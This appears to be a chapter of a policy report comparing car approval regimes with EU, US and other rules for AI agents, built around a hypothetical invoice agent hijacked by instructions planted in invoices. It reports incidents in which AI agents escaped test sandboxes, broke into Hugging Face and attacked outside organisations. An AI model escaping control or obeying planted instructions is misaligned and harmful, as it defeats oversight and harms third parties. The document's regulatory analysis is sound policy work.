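The United States does not require approval before ordinary cars are sold. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA, the road safety regulator, later buys and tests some of them. If a vehicle fails a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must tell owners and repair it, normally free of charge, and may face civil penalties. No federal safety standard covers cybersecurity, and NHTSA has issued only non-binding advice on it. A hackable car therefore breaks the law only if the weakness amounts to a safety defect. Fiat Chrysler did not concede that the weakness in the Jeep was one.

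ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, is voluntary. A company can ignore it, follow it, or follow it and hire a private firm to confirm compliance. A voluntary standard becomes mandatory in practice when a law, a contract or a large customer requires it.

| | Approval (UN vehicle rules) | Self-declaration (US vehicle law) | Voluntary standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An approval authority or its testing firm | The manufacturer; NHTSA tests a sample | The company, or a certifier it hires |
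| When | Before sale, with further checks afterwards | Mostly after sale | Whenever the company chooses |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | The manufacturer for its own tests and for recalls; taxpayers for NHTSA's tests | The company |
| Sanction | No sale, or withdrawal of the approval | Recall and civil penalties | Loss of a certificate and perhaps of customers |

Slow repairs seriously weaken car recalls, as in the Jeep's case. A hosted agent is much easier to recall, because the invoice agent's builder could withdraw the agent's permission to pay at all 1,000 customers within minutes. But an attack can reach them just as quickly. If one email worked on half of the copies, the €2.5 million loss calculated earlier could occur before anybody ordered a recall.

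### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically counts as an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that a company that builds an agent on another developer's model and puts it into service under its own name may be the system's "provider", and that the model developer's compliance does not cover that company. R155 similarly makes the car maker responsible for the whole product.

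Under Article 15, the Act's main security requirement for systems, high-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article mentions poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to make a model err. An instruction planted in an invoice would fit that description well.

The article does not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment or border control, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

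Missing standards were a large part of the reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a company that does so is legally presumed to comply with the matching rules. Without one, builders and assessors have to work out for themselves what Article 15 requires.

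The invoice agent would probably escape these duties even in 2028, because paying suppliers is not a listed purpose and the agent is not a safety component of a product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those meant only for automation or efficiency. A program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if it can't send an email, while an invoice agent that can make unlimited payments probably isn't. Transparency rules may require the builder to make clear to suppliers' staff that the agent writing to them is AI, but those rules do not address hijacking.

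For most listed purposes, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration. The EU's high-risk regime is therefore closer to American vehicle law than to R155, although it requires more paperwork before sale.

Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must test them against attack, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it falls in this group. Its AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The duties apply to the developer of the invoice agent's model if that model qualifies, but they don't cover the builder's choice of tools or the €5,000 limit.

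### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and hardware that connects to another device or network, a category that McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* calls broad. It excludes cars already covered by the EU's vehicle security rules. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess security risks, design their products accordingly and handle weaknesses throughout a support period. Most will assess their own products, but certain sensitive products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor.

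Whether the CRA covers the invoice agent depends on how the builder supplies it. Software that customers install is a product. The CRA also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to work, but it probably wouldn't cover an agent that customers use only through a website. So two builders could sell agents with the same model and the same power to make payments, and only one would have duties under the CRA.

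The reporting duties started early, on 11 September 2026, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Manufacturers must report weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, and the deadlines are much tighter than R155's. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform for these reports was live by 14 September.

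| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| R155 | The results of monitoring, including new attacks | At least once a year |
| US vehicle safety law | The manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists | Five working days |
| CRA | An exploited weakness or a severe incident | Warning within 24 hours; fuller notice within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a weakness, or one month after the fuller notice for an incident |
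| AI Act, models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's frontier AI law | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery |

The CRA's reporting deadlines suit conventional software flaws, which people find, exploit and eventually fix, but they fit prompt injection badly. At 2.4 false payments a year for each of 1,000 customers, the original invoice agent would suffer 2,400 successful attacks a year, or between six and seven a day. The builder might report every new wording as a separate weakness, in which case the authorities would receive near-identical reports every day. It might instead treat the model's tendency to follow planted instructions as one weakness and report it once, but the authorities would then learn little about how the attacks were changing.

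It is also unclear when a fix becomes "available" for the purposes of the final report, because nobody can remove the model's tendency completely. This is clearer for the redesigned agent. Once a payment program outside the model decides where money goes, the builder can say when it closed that route to theft. A sensible guideline would count such a restriction as a fix and call for a new report only when attackers find a way around it.

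Liability law adds some pressure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that agent providers must consider alongside the AI Act. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals, so a company that paid false invoices would have to rely on its contract with the builder.

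### Voluntary standards for agents

ETSI, a European standards organisation, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles, which run from design to disposal. It grew out of a British code of practice that asks developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, much as the section on updates recommends. EN 304 223 resembles the vehicle regime more closely than any other instrument discussed here, since it covers threats, suppliers, testing, updates and monitoring. But it is voluntary, and because it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, following it gives a builder no presumption of compliance with the Act.

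In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the initiative plans to work on security controls, testing, and ways to identify agents and limit their permissions. Its early documents were a request for information on securing agents and a concept paper on agent identity, with comments due in March and April. CAISI, the NIST centre that runs the initiative, has also published lessons from the hijacking contest described earlier. These publications are advisory. In May, *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) still recommended that CAISI publish voluntary security standards for leading developers.

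Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are voluntary but often influence procurement and regulators' expectations. Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, wants to use procurement deliberately, by making protection against poisoned models a condition of defence contracts. A 2026 defence law already requires the Pentagon to develop such a framework, but it sets no timetable for implementing it and covers only the Pentagon's suppliers. Mahmood therefore suggests that Congress impose minimum security standards on all large developers.

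Singapore's media and technology regulator published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The regulator asks companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, make named people accountable, require human approval at important points, and test and monitor the agent. For the invoice agent, the most useful advice is to limit what the agent can do from the start. Before measuring any hijacking rate, a company that followed this advice would question whether the agent should be able to make unlimited payments.

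### American access to models before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the US government access to their most capable models before release. The order expressly does not create a licensing scheme, and Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

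The government then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and access returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, the legal publication Lawfare also described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

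This arrangement gives the government some of the power of an approval authority without published requirements, whereas R155 authorities must share their methods with one another. A developer that can't read the American criteria can't know in advance which tests its model must pass. Builders are affected too. An invoice agent that ran on one of Anthropic's withdrawn models would have needed a replacement model for nearly three weeks, although nobody had found fault with the agent.

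### What each rule requires of the invoice agent

| Rule | Earlier steps it requires | Effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Management system, product description, risk assessment, protections, testing, reassessment after major changes, monitoring | None, because paying invoices is not a listed purpose |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Risk assessment, protections, testing and incident reports for the model | Binds only the model developer |
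| CRA | Risk assessment, protections, testing, security updates, monitoring, incident reports | If customers install the agent: reports now, the rest from December 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Risk assessment, protections, testing, control of updates, monitoring | Voluntary |
| NIST's initiative | None | Advice only |
| Singapore's framework | Risk assessment, limits on permissions, testing, monitoring | Voluntary |
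| US pre-release access | Government testing of the model | No duty for the builder, which may lose access to a model |

In December 2026, a European company could therefore lawfully give the original invoice agent, which can make an unlimited number of payments, access to its bank account even if no authority had examined the agent. No rule in the table requires a safety case like the one in R185, the new UN regulation on automated driving, or requires an outsider to attack the complete agent before it is deployed.

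### Enforcement after agents left their tests

The first major enforcement cases concern agents that were still under test. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

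California's law on the most powerful models, in force since 1 January 2026, did not require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to a state emergency office and do not have to be public.

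California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under more general laws on 16 November. According to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a term in state law for conduct that endangers the community, and wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published.

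The complaint also shows how hard it is to investigate without a clear reporting duty. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted documents. No court has ruled on these claims. Alabama's attorney general had issued a separate subpoena in August.

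The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists its questions, which include how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the replies. It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

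Approval before sale would not have settled that dispute, because these agents were not on sale. EU vehicle law likewise doesn't require type approval for prototypes that a manufacturer drives on the road in a specific test programme. R155's audit of the organisation covers development, but its purpose is to make the eventual product secure, and an auditor might never ask whether the tests endanger anyone else. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Those measures would address the July incident more directly than product approval would.

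### The case for approval

The main attraction of approval is control of market access. An authority that can refuse a product makes the company produce its evidence before anyone is harmed. After a sale, the authority has to find the problem itself and may then spend months arguing over documents. In an open letter to EU leaders, reported by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding EU duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results. Anthropic has argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Both positions concern powerful models, and neither is a demand that an authority approve every invoice agent.

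The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that if developers need a government's approval to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions, including ones that restrict speech. The American interventions of 2026 make this worry credible. Transformer called them arbitrary and suspected that a long feud with Anthropic led to the withdrawal of the company's model. But the danger comes mainly from unwritten criteria. Under R155, authorities check one another, which makes favouritism harder, and a law for agents could add deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

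A second benefit is one standard across many countries. Without one, an agent builder may face the CRA in Europe, separate state laws in America and advice in Singapore. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, is seeking agreement through the G7, G20 and UN, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. R155 is a useful precedent from cars, but it took more than three and a half years from the creation of its task force to adoption, and the United States, home to several leading model developers, is still outside the 1958 agreement on which it rests.

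Supporters of approval can also point out that R155's duties last as long as vehicles remain in use. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary standards, which a company can drop when money runs short. It is a weaker argument against self-declaration, because the CRA will require manufacturers to keep handling vulnerabilities for years after a sale, even though most of them will never need an authority's approval.

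### The case against approval

RANE, a risk analysis firm, warns that US limits on releasing and exporting leading models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Slower release can also delay security fixes. Mahmood responds that missing standards already cause delay. According to CAISI, security concerns are keeping US government agencies from adopting agents more widely. A buyer that trusts an approval can skip some of its own checks, so adoption may not slow even if release does. This is plausible for government departments and banks, but less so for a small company that would have bought the agent anyway.

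Cost is a stronger objection. In Regulation 2026/1744, the EU's legislators accepted that complying with the AI Act had become more burdensome than expected, and they extended relief for small firms to slightly larger ones. An estimate for the invoice agent suggests that regular testing would cost more than the certification audit. An audit on the Italian model takes up to three people up to 21 days. At €1,000 per person per day, it would cost up to €63,000, or €21,000 for each year of a three-year certificate, before the yearly surveillance audits. If two testers also attacked the agent for three weeks every three months, their 120 working days would cost €120,000 a year at the same rate.

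| Cost per customer each year | Builder with 1,000 customers | Builder with 10 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the organisation | €21 | €2,100 |
| Tests of the agent | €120 | €12,000 |

The original agent loses about €12,000 a year per customer to false payments. For the small builder, testing alone would cost as much as the attacks. Simplifying the paperwork would help little, since most of the cost is testing. Sharing test results would help more. If an authority tested each model once with a standard set of tools, builders would pay only to test what they had added.

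On the same figures, if one assessor works 220 days a year, auditing 1,000 builders would take about 95 people and testing their agents about 545, so the shortage would be mainly in testing. Europe was late in creating national assessment arrangements even for a less demanding task. Regulation 2026/1744 gives that delay as one reason for the heavier burden, and lets some existing assessment bodies work on AI before they have completed their formal designation. An approval law that took effect before there were enough testers would either stop sales or lead to superficial tests. The law could apply first to the agents that can do the most damage and expand as testers gained experience.

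An agent may also change every week, which is too often for an authority to approve each version. The change plans described in the section on updates address much of this problem, but new tools and higher payment limits should still need permission, however often the builder wants them.

The hardest objection is that rules are difficult to enforce against services from abroad. If a country refuses to register an unapproved car, the owner can't lawfully drive it on public roads. An agent can operate without being registered, and may run on a server in a country with no such rules. The AI Act applies to foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU, and the Commission's questions to two American companies show that it intends to use its powers abroad. A large developer with European customers has reason to cooperate, but a small builder with no staff or assets in Europe may ignore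 a fine.

A law could place the check at something the country does control, which for the invoice agent is the bank. Banks could require companies to register any agent that makes payments, and refuse logins from agents without valid approval. A company could still hide an agent behind an employee's login, much as a driver can use false plates, but the company itself would then risk a penalty and perhaps the loss of its insurance. This method would work less well for an agent that only sends emails or edits files, because those actions don't go through an institution like a bank.

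### Setting the threshold by possible damage

These objections are stronger against approving every agent than against approving a few. The AI Act selects systems mainly by purpose, so it misses the invoice agent. A rule on hijacking could instead select them by how much an attacker could make them pay, delete or disclose before somebody stopped them. If the threshold were €100,000, the original agent would need approval, since thirty false invoices at the limit would cost €150,000. A self-declaration would be enough if the builder capped total payments at €50,000 a day and the company checked each day's payments before the next day's began.

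Builders would then have a financial reason to reduce permissions, which protects customers even if no test predicts the next attack. The authority would need to confirm that ordinary software enforces the cap, which takes far less time than measuring a hijacking rate. It would also need to add up the exposure across customers. If a builder had 1,000 customers and a cap of €50,000 at each, a single email could still cost them €50 million in a day, so a threshold based on the exposure of one company would miss the largest risk.
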